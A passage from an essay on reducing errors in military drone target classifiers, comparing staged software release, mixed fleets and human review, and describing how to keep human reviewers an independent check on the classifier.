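The figures for four classifiers assume that only one of them has a flaw. If each has its own flaw, the total without a trial is again 60, spread over four incidents. Only the trial reduces the total, because it reveals a flaw before most drones have it. The trial is also cheaper, so an army that can afford only one of these measures should usually choose staged release.

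A trial can miss a flaw, and an enemy who has found a way to fool new software can wait until every drone has it. A mixed fleet limits the damage in both cases. An army could get some of this benefit cheaply by leaving an older, well-tested classifier with no known fault in part of the fleet. But if engineers made the new classifier by retraining the old one, the two will probably share many errors.

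### When a human reviewer is an independent check

People make different mistakes from machines, so they should be good at catching machines' errors. *LAION-C* (2025) measured an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and image models, where 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Many of the networks in Meding and colleagues' study scored about 0.7 with one another.

People's errors may also be less correlated with one another than AI models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' errors in forecasting events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This suggests that a second person may add more as a check than a second model, although forecasting is very different from target recognition and the models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

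These figures come from people who judged for themselves. An officer who sees a box labelled "rifle, 96 percent" before looking at the image has already been given an answer, as the Patriot operators had. The screen could instead show the unlabelled image and ask what the officer sees before revealing the classifier's answer. Supervisors could also mix in images of harmless objects falsely labelled "target", with no weapon connected to the system, and count how many the officer approves. If the officer approves nearly all of them, the review is not an effective check on the classifier.

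The reviewer also needs different information, which the people who reviewed the outdated entry at Minab lacked. A reviewer can spot a turtle labelled "rifle" from the drone's picture alone, but catching other mistakes requires recent reports, a map of protected sites or someone who knows the area. The reviewer must have the authority to stop the attack.

Independent review takes time. If a fleet proposes 200 attacks an hour, a single reviewer has 18 seconds for each, about as long as some Israeli officers reportedly spent on Lavender's targets. Giving each target two minutes would require seven reviewers working without a break. An army that can't provide that many can reduce the number of attacks, but if it lets reviewers hurry instead, it gradually loses the independent judgement they were meant to provide.
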